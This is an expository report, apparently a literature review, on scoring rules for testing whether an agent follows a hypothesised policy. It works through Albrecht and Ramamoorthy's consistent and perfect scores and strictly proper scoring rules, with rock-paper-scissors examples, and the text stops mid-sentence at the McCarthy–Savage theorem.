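# Scoring whether an agent's actions match a stated policy: consistent and perfect scores

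## The question: is the agent following this policy?

A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the probability of each action an agent could take next. The agent may be a person, a robot or a trading program. The history at a given moment consists of the past signals observed, such as board positions or prices, and the past actions of all the agents involved. Anyone who has to cooperate with an agent, compete with it or police it would like to know its policy, but can rarely see it directly. An observer can instead hypothesize a policy, watch the agent act, and check whether the actions fit. One way to check is to compute a score from the observed actions and the probabilities that the hypothesized policy gave them. Statistics, game theory and artificial intelligence all bear on which scores suit this purpose and how much they can establish.

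Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, posed the problem in a general form. At each time step, every agent receives a signal, and all agents simultaneously choose an action from a finite set. $H^t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $a^t$ is the action the watched agent then takes. This agent follows a *true policy* $\pi$, which the observer never sees directly. The observer supposes that it follows a *hypothesised policy* $\pi^*$, which assigns probability $\pi^*(H^t)[a]$ to action $a$ after history $H^t$. The question is whether $\pi^* = \pi$.

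A policy can be any program that turns a history into action probabilities, including one that learns as it goes. The only real restriction applies when the agent knows things the observer does not, such as its own payoffs. The hypothesis must then include a guess at this private information, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy require the guess to be a deterministic function of the observed history.

Textbook methods for testing whether a model could have produced some data usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of one die, where no throw affects another and the odds never change. An agent that reacts to the past breaks both conditions. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might always play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. The probability that this player chooses paper is 1 after the opponent plays rock and 0 after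 anything else, so it changes from round to round and depends on the opponent's previous move. If the observer is the opponent, the probability depends on the observer's own moves.

### Five actions that refute nothing

A small example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy shows the difficulty. Two agents each choose among three actions. Agent 1 observes agent 2 and has a hypothesis that gives new probabilities for agent 2's actions at every step. The last column shows the probability of the action agent 2 took.

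| Step | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Hypothesised probabilities of agent 2's actions 1, 2, 3 | Probability of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 |

Agent 2 mostly takes actions that were unlikely under the hypothesis. But agent 1 cannot reject the hypothesis outright, because every action taken had a positive probability, as Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016) point out about the same table in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. In these five steps, agent 1 could have rejected it outright only if agent 2 had taken action 1 at step 4, which the hypothesis rules out.

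Everything else is a matter of degree and is hard to interpret. Multiplying the last column gives 0.00048, or about 1 in 2,100. A probability this low doesn't by itself show that the agent is departing from the policy, because even the most probable run, taking one action from each of the five rows as they stand, has a probability of only 0.0504. After a few hundred steps, almost any policy that randomises, including the true one, will give any run of actions a tiny probability. The observer also can't collect a hundred actions under the first row and count how often action 2 turns up, because each row yields a single action and the history that produced it may never recur.

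### What an unnoticed wrong model costs

An observer who uses the best available model without asking whether it is true can do much worse than one with the right model. Albrecht (2016) gave an example in the talk *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth*. A human plays rock, paper, scissors in that order, over and over. A robot models the human as drawing every move from one fixed set of probabilities, which it estimates from the frequencies so far. These estimates approach one third each. If the human really did choose at random with equal probabilities, every reply would win, draw or lose equally often, for an expected payoff of 0 (a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1). The robot therefore finds nothing to exploit and earns 0 per round on average, whereas the right model would let it win every round. Over 300 rounds, the difference is 300 points. More data do not help, because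 the frequencies only get closer to one third and the wrong model seems to fit better and better.

Real players are less regular, but their averages can mislead in the same way. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students played 300 rounds each in groups of six. On average, they chose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.32, close to the even mix. But their successive moves were correlated, and players who had just won tended to repeat the winning move.

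*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) checked the records of 500 people, 50 moves each, against the even mix. Each test it used fails a truly random player about one time in twenty, so about 25 of 500 random players would fail by chance. A test of move frequencies rejected the even mix for 36 people. A test of move order, which counts the unbroken runs of a single move, rejected it for 210. Almost all the evidence against the even mix therefore came from the order of the moves.

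Players who spot a pattern of this kind can use it to score points. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analysed games between people and simple bots, one of which follows Albrecht's cycle 90 per cent of the time. People won between 57.9 and 66.5 per cent of rounds against the four simplest bots, compared with the third they would win by guessing. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, found that frontier language models win more often than people do, and against more complex patterns.

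### Relative and absolute support

A natural remedy is to compare several candidate policies using Bayesian reasoning. The observer gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed actions, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because of this rescaling, the resulting posterior probabilities divide all of the observer's belief among the candidates, even if every candidate predicts badly.

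Suppose the robot considers two possible policies for its cycling opponent: the even mix, and a mix that plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. One turn of the cycle has probability 1/27 under the even mix and 1/32 under the rock-heavy one, so every turn multiplies the odds in favour of the even mix by 32/27, or about 1.19. If the robot starts with equal priors, its posterior probability for the even mix passes 99 per cent within 90 rounds, and after 300 rounds the odds exceed twenty million to one. The even mix is still false, because the true policy gave every move after the first a probability of 1.

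The robot's error is an instance of a general result. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that when data are drawn independently from a distribution that is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates near the candidates closest to that distribution. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the version for a finite list of candidates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes an extension to learners whose actions affect what they observe, provided that their mix of actions stabilizes.

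Even the closest candidate may match the agent's policy poorly. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that a model holding all the posterior probability may still be "almost arbitrarily incorrect", since it only has to give the observed actions a probability above zero. The calculation visibly fails only when every candidate gives those actions probability zero. Albrecht and colleagues construct such a case, in which an agent switches at random between a type that always takes action A and a type that always takes action B, but the observer considers only two candidates, that the agent is always the first type or always the second. Once both actions have appeared, both candidates have probability zero and the posterior is undefined.

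A posterior thus measures relative support, meaning how well a policy predicts the actions compared with the others on the list. The observer of the five-row table wants to know about absolute support, meaning whether this policy, taken on its own, could plausibly have produced these actions. A *rejection test* checks for absolute support, while a *comparison test* checks whether a rival policy predicts the same actions better.

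### Scores and thresholds

A *score function* takes the observed actions and the hypothesised action probabilities at each step and returns one number, with higher numbers favouring the hypothesis. The observer rejects the hypothesis if the number falls below a threshold. (If the number measures a mismatch, its negative serves as the score.)

Early tests compared action frequencies. Foster and Young published one in 2003 and summarised it in *Regret testing* (2006). A player assumes that the opponent does not react to past play, forms a hypothesis about how often the opponent takes each action, and compares it with the frequencies over a recent stretch of play. The player keeps the hypothesis unless the data are too improbable under it, and otherwise picks a new one at random. Conitzer and Sandholm gave an exact rule in *AWESOME* (2003, journal version 2007). They divide play into epochs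 and accept the hypothesis if, for every action, the observed frequency differs from the hypothesised probability by less than a threshold $\epsilon$.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy saw two difficulties with this approach, and the five-row table shows both. One is choosing the threshold $\epsilon$. Agent 2 took actions 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The hypothesised probabilities, averaged over the five rows, are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46. The largest gap is 0.18, so the hypothesis passes if $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.1, and nothing in the table favours one value over the other.

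The other difficulty is choosing which score to use. If agent 2 had taken the same five actions in the order 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, the run's probability under the five rows would have been 0.02016, 42 times the probability of the order observed. The gap would still have been 0.18, because averaging ignores which probabilities applied when the agent took each action.

Conitzer and Sandholm had already identified two problems with using a fixed threshold and epochs of fixed length. A true hypothesis, unless it is deterministic, has some constant chance of failing in each epoch by bad luck, so it eventually fails. If that chance is 1 per cent, the hypothesis has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred epochs. The rule also cannot distinguish the hypothesis from a false one that lies within $\epsilon$ of it. They address both problems by shrinking the threshold while lengthening the epochs fast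 enough to keep bad luck rare. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which compares frequencies batch by batch, faces the same trade-off, since a generous threshold gives an opponent room to deviate unnoticed.

Some work still uses thresholds set by hand. Cross and colleagues study an agent, built on a language model, that gives each of its hypotheses about an opponent a value between −1 and 1. After every round the value moves 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if the hypothesis predicted the opponent's move, and towards −1 if it did not. The agent trusts a hypothesis whose value exceeds 0.7. A single miss lowers even a hypothesis at the maximum to 0.4. The opponents are bots that depart from their patterns in up to a tenth of rounds, so the true hypothesis keeps falling below the threshold until a couple of correct predictions restore it. Cross and colleagues report that performance is not sensitive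 to the choice of 0.7, as can happen in a game this forgiving. But the threshold does not show how often a true hypothesis will fall below it.

### The statistical terms

Thresholds from statistics do provide that information. For example, a crude score for the five-row table is the number of steps at which agent 2 took an action with the highest hypothesised probability, including ties. This happened only at step 4, so the observed score is 1.

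The *expected value* of a score is its long-run average, with each possible score weighted by its probability. If the hypothesis is true, the chances of a hit at the five steps are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 (at step 5 two actions tie), so the expected value is their sum, 3.2. The *p-value* is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a score at least as unfavourable as the one observed. Here that means one hit or none, so with the five rows held fixed the p-value is 0.0496 + 0.0048 = 0.0544. The observer rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below the *significance level*, a threshold chosen in advance. The hypothesis would be rejected at a level of 0.1 but, narrowly, not at 0.05. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set the level at 0.01 in their main experiments.

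A *false rejection* is the rejection of a true hypothesis. The probability of a false rejection is at most the significance level, whichever score is used, so a single test at level 0.05 rejects a true hypothesis at most one time in twenty. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, and it depends on the true policy. For a given score and number of actions, a stricter significance level makes false rejections less likely but also lowers power.

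Some recent work also avoids rejecting a belief over small errors. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) treats a player's belief about the opponents as correct if it lies within a set distance of their real strategies. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) keeps such a tolerance but replaces the frequency comparison with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best of all possible strategies fits the observations than the best strategy within the tolerance.

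A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Ganzfried's combined test of frequency and order did not reject the even mix for 305 of the 500 players, and Ganzfried concludes that these 305 were following it. The test cannot support that conclusion, because fifty moves is a small sample and some patterns show up in neither frequency nor order. For example, a player who always copies the last move of an evenly randomising opponent produces a sequence that neither test can distinguish from random play, though the opponent could predict every move.

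Using a p-value therefore settles where to put the threshold but not which score to use. With the count of hits, for example, a hypothesis that gives all three actions equal probability at every step can never be rejected at a significance level below 1. Every action ties for most likely, so the score is five out of five whatever the agent does, and the p-value is always 1. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a minimum standard for scores, which they called *consistent*, and an ideal, which they called *perfect*. A score is consistent if its expected value is highest, possibly in a tie, when the hypothesised policy is the true one, and perfect if only the true policy reaches that maximum.

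## What makes a score consistent or perfect, and how to check

To state these two definitions exactly, let $\pi$ be the true policy, $\pi'$ any policy an observer might hypothesise, and $z(\mathbf{a}, \pi')$ the score that the actions $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^t)$ receive under $\pi'$. The hypotheses with the highest expected score form the set

$$\Pi^z(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi}\left[ z(\mathbf{a}, \pi') \right],$$

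where $\mathbf{a} \sim \pi$ means that the actions come from the true policy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call $z$ consistent if $\pi$ belongs to $\Pi^z(\pi)$ for every possible true policy and every number of steps $t$. They call it perfect if it is consistent and $\pi$ is always the only member.

The expectation keeps the histories as they occurred and redraws only the watched agent's action at each step. A policy therefore affects the score only through the action probabilities it gives after those histories. Two policies that differ only after other histories always get the same score, so "the only member" has to mean the only set of probabilities at the histories that occurred.

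Consistency is a weak requirement. A score that equals 1 whatever the agent does is consistent, because all hypotheses tie. The count of hits from the five-row table is not consistent, because it counted an action tied for most likely as a full hit. When the true probabilities of two actions are 0.7 and 0.3, the true policy has an expected score of 0.7 hits per step, while a hypothesis that gives both actions equal probability has an expected score of 1. The count becomes consistent if an action tied with one other counts as half a hit, an action tied with two others as a third, and so on. The equal-probability hypothesis then has an expected score of only 0.5, and no hypothesis can have one above 0.7. The count is still not perfect, because a hypothesis of 0.51 and 0.49 also has an expected score of 0.7, as does one of 0.99 and 0.01.

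Both definitions concern expected values, so even with a consistent score, a false hypothesis can outscore the true one by luck. With the amended count, an observer who wrongly thinks the second action is more likely at every step will score more hits than the true policy in about 16 per cent of five-step records. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, note that a scheme that rewards only the top scorer depends on the probability of outscoring the others, which has no direct link to the expected score. The case for consistency is strongest when scores are averaged over many observations.

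Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat consistency as a minimum requirement because they interpret a score as a kind of likelihood, where higher values suggest that the hypothesis is correct. They did not know whether a perfect score exists in general, and they left open whether a test needs one. Forecasters had long used strictly proper scoring rules, which have the required property for single predictions.

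### A procedure for checking

The forecasting literature also offers a simple way to expose a bad score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster who believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and whose payment equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she states her true beliefs, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.70, so the payment rewards her for exaggerating.

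The same comparison works for policies:

1. Choose true probabilities for a single step. They should be unequal, and none should be 0 or 1. With two actions, 0.7 and 0.3 will do.
2. Find the expected score of the true policy. For each action, calculate the score that the true policy would get if the agent took it, multiply by the action's true probability, and add up the results.
3. Do the same for the uniform policy, which gives every action equal probability. The scores change, but the weights do not, because the agent is still following the true policy.
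4. Do the same for the policy that always picks the likeliest action.

If either alternative has a higher expected score than the true policy, the score is not consistent. The uniform policy exposes scores that reward vagueness, and the most-likely-action policy exposes scores that reward overconfidence. Equal true probabilities are a poor choice in step 1 because they make the true policy identical to the uniform policy.

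Consistency must hold for every number of steps, so a one-step counterexample is enough to refute it. For many scores, checking the one-step case is also enough to establish consistency. If a score averages separate scores for each step, its expected value is the average of the one-step expected values. Each step also has its own history, so a hypothesis can set its probabilities at one step without affecting those at another. Such a score is therefore consistent for any number of steps if it is consistent for one. A score that pools actions from several steps before comparing them with the hypothesis has to be checked for several different numbers of steps.

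Passing the check is not a proof, because the score may still fail for another hypothesis or another true policy. A proof must cover all of them. The argument for the amended count of hits does so, because the expected number of hits at a step can never exceed the largest true probability, and the true policy always reaches that limit.

When there are too many possible action sequences to list, an observer can estimate the expected scores by sampling actions from the chosen true policy and averaging the resulting scores. Detecting small differences between expected scores requires many samples.

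### Three scores and the claims about them

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores in their experiments. With $\pi^*$ as the hypothesised policy and $H^\tau$ as the history at step $\tau$, they are

$$z_1 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \frac{\pi^*(H^\tau)[a^\tau]}{\max_a \pi^*(H^\tau)[a]}$$

$$z_2 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \Big( 1 - \sum_a \pi^*(H^\tau)[a] \,\big|\, \pi^*(H^\tau)[a^\tau] - \pi^*(H^\tau)[a] \,\big| \Big)$$

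$$z_3 = \sum_a \min\Big( \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} [a^\tau = a], \;\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi^*(H^\tau)[a] \Big)$$

where $[a^\tau = a]$ is 1 if the agent took action $a$ at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, explains them in words. The first score, $z_1$, is the average ratio of the observed action's probability to the largest probability on offer. For $z_2$, one imagines drawing another action from the hypothesis at each step and finds the expected difference between its probability and that of the observed action. Subtracting this from 1 makes higher scores favourable. The third, $z_3$, measures the overlap between the observed action frequencies and the hypothesised probabilities averaged over all steps.

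The five-row table of agent 2's actions illustrates $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. At step 1, the hypothesised probabilities were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and agent 2 took action 2. The contribution to $z_1$ is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. For $z_2$, the differences from 0.1 are 0.2, 0 and 0.5. Their average, weighted by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, is 0.36, so the contribution is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Averaging the contributions over the five steps gives $z_1$ = 0.470 and $z_2$ = 0.772. For $z_3$, the smaller of the observed frequency and the averaged probability is 0.2 for action 1, 0.22 for action 2 and 0.4 for action 3. Adding these gives $z_3$ = 0.82.

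Albrecht and Ramamoorthy state that $z_1$ and $z_3$ are "generally consistent", that $z_2$ is consistent for two actions but not necessarily for more, and that none of the three is perfect. They give no derivation. Albrecht's thesis and the later article by Albrecht and colleagues repeat the statement unchanged.

### What the check shows

The table gives the expected scores for one step when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

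| Hypothesis | Probabilities | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.58 |
| Uniform policy | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always the likeliest action | 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

None of the three scores is consistent under the published definition. For $z_1$ and $z_2$, the uniform policy has a higher expected score than the true policy, and for $z_3$, the most-likely-action policy does. Checking only one of these alternatives would have missed at least one failure.

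The uniform policy always gets the maximum score of 1 from $z_1$, because all its actions tie for the largest probability. The true policy gets 1 when the agent takes the likelier action but only 0.3/0.7 when it takes the other, so its expected score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.429 = 0.829. The uniform policy also always gets the maximum of 1 from $z_2$, because the differences between its probabilities are all zero. With any number of actions, both scores fail whenever some actions the true policy might take are likelier than others, because the true policy's expected score is then less than 1.

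Excluding the uniform policy as a special case would not help. A hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.4 is wrong but not uniform, and its expected score is 0.900 under $z_1$ and 0.908 under $z_2$, both well above the true policy's. The closer a hypothesis is to uniform, the higher its expected score. More data would not help either, because both scores are averages over steps. If the true probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, the true policy's expected score is about 0.17 below the uniform policy's, whether after one step or a million.

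The claims about $z_1$ and $z_2$ do match a weaker property, that more likely actions get higher scores. $z_1$ has this property for any number of actions, while $z_2$ has it for two actions but can lack it for three. If the hypothesised probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, $z_2$ gives 0.94 to the most likely action and 0.96 to each of the others. A score with the weaker property only ranks actions under a single hypothesis, whereas a consistent score must rank hypotheses.

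### Why the fault in $z_3$ fades

With a single observation, the observed action has frequency 1 and every other action has frequency 0, so the overlap is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed action. This is the same as the forecaster's payment. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) analyses this score for two outcomes and finds that a forecaster does best by claiming certainty in the more likely one. It also notes that people use the score in machine learning, where it is called the mean probability rate.

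With more steps the fault shrinks, though not steadily. After two steps, the agent has taken the first action zero, one or two times with probabilities 0.09, 0.42 and 0.49. The expected $z_3$ is 0.706 for the true policy and 0.710 for the uniform policy. This difference of 0.004 is hard to detect by simulation, because the two scores differ by 0.2 in one direction or the other on each draw. It takes about 10,000 draws for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

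After three steps, the expected score is 0.794 for the true policy, 0.710 for the uniform policy and 0.700 for the likeliest-action policy. The score now passes the check, but it is still not consistent, because a hypothesis of 2/3 and 1/3 has a higher expected score, 0.805. After ten steps, the true policy does have the highest expected score, 0.888.

This pattern arises because, with two actions, $z_3$ equals 1 minus the absolute difference between the first action's observed frequency and its average hypothesised probability. The expected score is therefore highest when the average hypothesised probability equals the median frequency, whereas the true probability is the mean frequency. The median frequency of the first action is 1 after one step, 1/2 after two, 2/3 after three and 0.7 after ten, which are exactly the best hypotheses at those lengths. The median number of times an agent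 takes an action differs from the mean number by less than one, so the true policy's shortfall after $t$ steps is less than $1/t$. With $k$ actions, adding up the same bound for each action gives a shortfall of less than $k/(2t)$.

The claim that $z_3$ is consistent is therefore nearly right for long records. But the score is far from perfect because it uses only averages. If an agent alternates between two actions, the true policy and the even mix both score 1 after any even number of steps. The robot that modelled a cycling rock-paper-scissors player as an even mix would have learned nothing from $z_3$, since its wrong model scores 1 after every full cycle.

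### A repair that can leave nothing

Brehmer and Gneiting show that one can often turn an inconsistent score into a consistent one mechanically. For each policy $\pi'$ an observer might propose, one finds the hypothesis with the highest expected score when actions come from $\pi'$, and scores that hypothesis in place of $\pi'$. An observer can no longer gain by exaggerating, because proposing the policy they believe already gives them the score of the most profitable exaggeration.

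The repair, applied to one step of $z_3$, replaces each hypothesis with one that is certain of the original's most likely action. The result is essentially the amended count of hits, which is consistent but ignores everything about a hypothesis except which action it makes most likely. For $z_1$ and $z_2$, the uniform hypothesis is best whatever the true policy, so the repaired scores equal 1 for every hypothesis and every action, which makes them consistent but uninformative.

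### Reading the definition the other way round

The definition fixes the true policy and varies the hypothesis. Someone defending the three scores might suggest that the authors meant instead to fix the hypothesis, vary the policy that generates the actions, and require the expected score to be highest when the agent follows the hypothesis. Their remark that a hypothesis "can maximise" the score only if it is true is loose enough to allow this reading.

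It does not fix $z_1$ or $z_2$. Suppose the hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that follows it has an expected $z_1$ of 0.829, but an agent that always takes the first action gets 1. Under $z_2$ the two figures are 0.832 and 0.88. All scores that average over steps have this problem. An agent's expected score at each step is a weighted average of the scores of the individual actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will therefore do at least as well as one that follows the hypothesis. The two can tie only if all the actions that the hypothesis allows have the same score. With two actions, this happens under $z_1$ and $z_2$ only when both are equally likely or one is certain.

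The reversed reading does not work for $z_3$ either. After one step, the expected overlap is 0.58 for the agent that follows the hypothesis and 0.70 for the one that always takes the first action. After ten steps, an agent that takes the first action at exactly seven prearranged steps gets a perfect overlap of 1, while an agent that draws its actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected overlap of 0.888, because its frequencies vary by chance.

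### What depends on consistency

These failures do not invalidate Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, because their analysis of it never uses consistency. They call consistency "formally unnecessary" and recommend it only as a guide to designing scores.

This is because their test compares the score of the observed actions with the scores of actions simulated from the hypothesised policy. It scores both under that same hypothesis and never compares the scores of two hypotheses. In the five-row table, agent 2's actions have a $z_1$ of 0.470, whereas the expected value would be 0.813 if the hypothesis were true. The gap is evidence against the hypothesis, but with only five steps it doesn't count for much unless we know how widely $z_1$ varies by chance. The uniform hypothesis would give the same actions a score of 1, but the test doesn't use that score.

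A comparison test, in which an observer picks the hypothesis with the highest score, needs a consistent score. With $z_1$ or $z_2$, the observer would always pick the uniform policy if it was on the list, however the agent behaved. A rejection test does not need a consistent score.

The reversed calculation is more relevant to rejection tests, where the hypothesis stays fixed and the true policy is unknown. It shows that a departure from the hypothesis can raise the score. An observer who expects a $z_1$ of 0.829 and rejects the hypothesis only when the score is too low will never catch an agent that always takes the more likely action and scores 1. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoid this by counting a large deviation in either direction as evidence against the hypothesis.

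### Other meanings of "consistent"

In forecasting, a score can only be consistent for a named target, as Gneiting (2009) stresses in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Gneiting considers forecasters who must state a single number, such as tomorrow's price. A scoring function is consistent for the mean if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the mean of the distribution, and strictly consistent if no other number does as well. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting credits Murphy and Daan with introducing the term in 1985.

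A simulation in the same paper shows that a score that does not match the target can favor a less informed forecaster. A statistician who knows exactly how a volatile asset price arises forecasts its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price distribution is so skewed that its median lies far below its mean. The same mismatch between mean and median spoils $z_3$ in short records.

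An observer testing a policy wants the whole set of action probabilities, not a single number. Fissler and colleagues note that forecasters usually use the term *propriety* instead of consistency for that target. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score, possibly in a tie, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. For a single step, "consistent" in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's sense means proper, and "perfect" means strictly proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, however, uses "proper" only for the strict version, and notes that under the looser usage a rule that always gives a score of 0 would count as proper.

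A score can meet the strict standard for one target but only the loose standard for another. For example, a forecaster might name one outcome and be scored on whether it occurs. If there are finitely many outcomes, this score is strictly consistent for the most likely outcome. As a score for the whole distribution, it is proper but not strictly proper (Brehmer and Gneiting note this for the two-outcome case), because many distributions share the same most likely outcome.

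Statisticians also call a *test* consistent against a given alternative if its power, the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when that alternative is true, tends to 1 as observations accumulate. This property neither implies nor follows from the consistency of the score. A score that always equals 1 is consistent, but no test based on it can tell any two policies apart. Conversely, $z_1$ is not consistent, yet it can support a consistent test. Suppose the hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, but the agent chooses evenly between them. The average $z_1$ then settles near 0.714, instead of the 0.829 expected if the hypothesis were true. As the record grows, chance variation around these values shrinks towards zero, so the probability that the test rejects the hypothesis tends to 1.

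## Scores that single out the true action probabilities

The strictly proper scoring rules used in forecasting give only the true probabilities the highest expected score. They are the kind of perfect score that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy thought might be hard to find, even for agents with a restricted range of policies. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace these rules back to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Good proposed another such score in 1952, and McCarthy stated the general property in 1956. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do not cite Brier, Good or McCarthy.

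Each of these rules scores a single prediction. The average of one rule's scores over all steps is a perfect score for the action probabilities at the histories that occurred.

### Three strictly proper scores

Take a single step, and let $p_a$ be the probability that the hypothesised policy gives to action $a$. If the agent takes action $a$, the three standard scores are

$$\text{logarithmic: } \ln p_a \qquad \text{quadratic: } 2p_a - \sum_b p_b^2 \qquad \text{spherical: } \frac{p_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b p_b^2}}$$

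where the sums run over all the available actions.

At step 1 of the five-row table, the hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and agent 2 took action 2. The log score is ln 0.1, or −2.30. The squared probabilities add up to 0.46, so the quadratic score is 0.2 − 0.46 = −0.26 and the spherical score is 0.1/√0.46, or 0.15. Over the five steps, the average log score is −1.53, the average quadratic score is 0.07 and the average spherical score is 0.38.

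The quadratic and spherical scores closely resemble $z_3$ and $z_1$, which fail to single out the true probabilities. After one step, $z_3$ equals $p_a$, which rewards exaggeration. The quadratic score doubles $p_a$ and subtracts a penalty that grows with the hypothesis's confidence. With two actions, the penalty is 1 for a certain hypothesis and 0.5 for a uniform one. The spherical score replaces the denominator of $z_1$, the largest probability, with the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The uniform policy always got the maximum from $z_1$, but its spherical score with two actions is only 0.71, and a hypothesis that is rightly more confident can score higher.

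Sources differ in the sign and scale of their scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, as this report does. Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent authors, reverse the sign so that lower scores are better. Under that convention, the Brier score is 1 minus the quadratic score, though for two outcomes it is common to use half of that, as Lindgren (2026) points out in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*. A quadratic score of 0.58 can therefore appear elsewhere as a Brier score of 0.42 or, for two outcomes, 0.21.

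### Why no other hypothesis does as well

Let $q_a$ be the true probability of action $a$. Under the log score, the true policy's expected score exceeds the hypothesis's by

$$\sum_a q_a \ln q_a - \sum_a q_a \ln p_a = \sum_a q_a \ln \frac{q_a}{p_a}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of closeness that decides which wrong candidate a Bayesian observer ends up believing. To see that it is never negative, note that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only when $x = 1$. Setting $x = p_a/q_a$ for each action that the agent might take, and summing over those actions, gives

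$$\sum_a q_a \ln \frac{p_a}{q_a} \;\le\; \sum_a q_a \left( \frac{p_a}{q_a} - 1 \right) = \sum_a p_a - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if $p_a = q_a$ for every action the agent might take. Those probabilities already add up to 1, which leaves nothing for the hypothesis to give to other actions. (If the hypothesis gives probability zero to an action that the agent might take, its expected score is minus infinity and the result is immediate.)

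For the quadratic score, the hypothesis has an expected score of

$$2\sum_a q_a p_a - \sum_a p_a^2 = \sum_a q_a^2 - \sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the hypothesis. The second is the squared distance between the hypothesised and true probabilities, which is zero only when they are identical.

It can be shown geometrically that the expected spherical score is highest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. If each list of probabilities is treated as a vector, the expected score is the length of the true vector multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is highest when they point the same way. Because the entries of each vector add up to 1, two that point the same way must be equal.

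The table gives the expected scores for one step when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Hypothesis | Probabilities | Log | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.611 | 0.58 | 0.762 |
| A little too confident | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.639 | 0.56 | 0.752 |
| Not confident enough | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.632 | 0.56 | 0.749 |
| Uniform policy | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
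| Always the likeliest action | 1, 0 | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.700 |

The true policy leads in every column, but its leads are small compared with the random variation in a single step. Under the quadratic score, its expected lead over the uniform policy reaches twice the standard error after about 84 steps. Its lead over the hypothesis that the action probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 takes about 336 steps to reach that threshold.

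### The convex functions behind the scores

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage describes all of them. It applies to any score that is always finite, except that it may be minus infinity when the agent takes an action to which the hypothesis gave probability zero. Such a score is strictly proper if and only if it has the form

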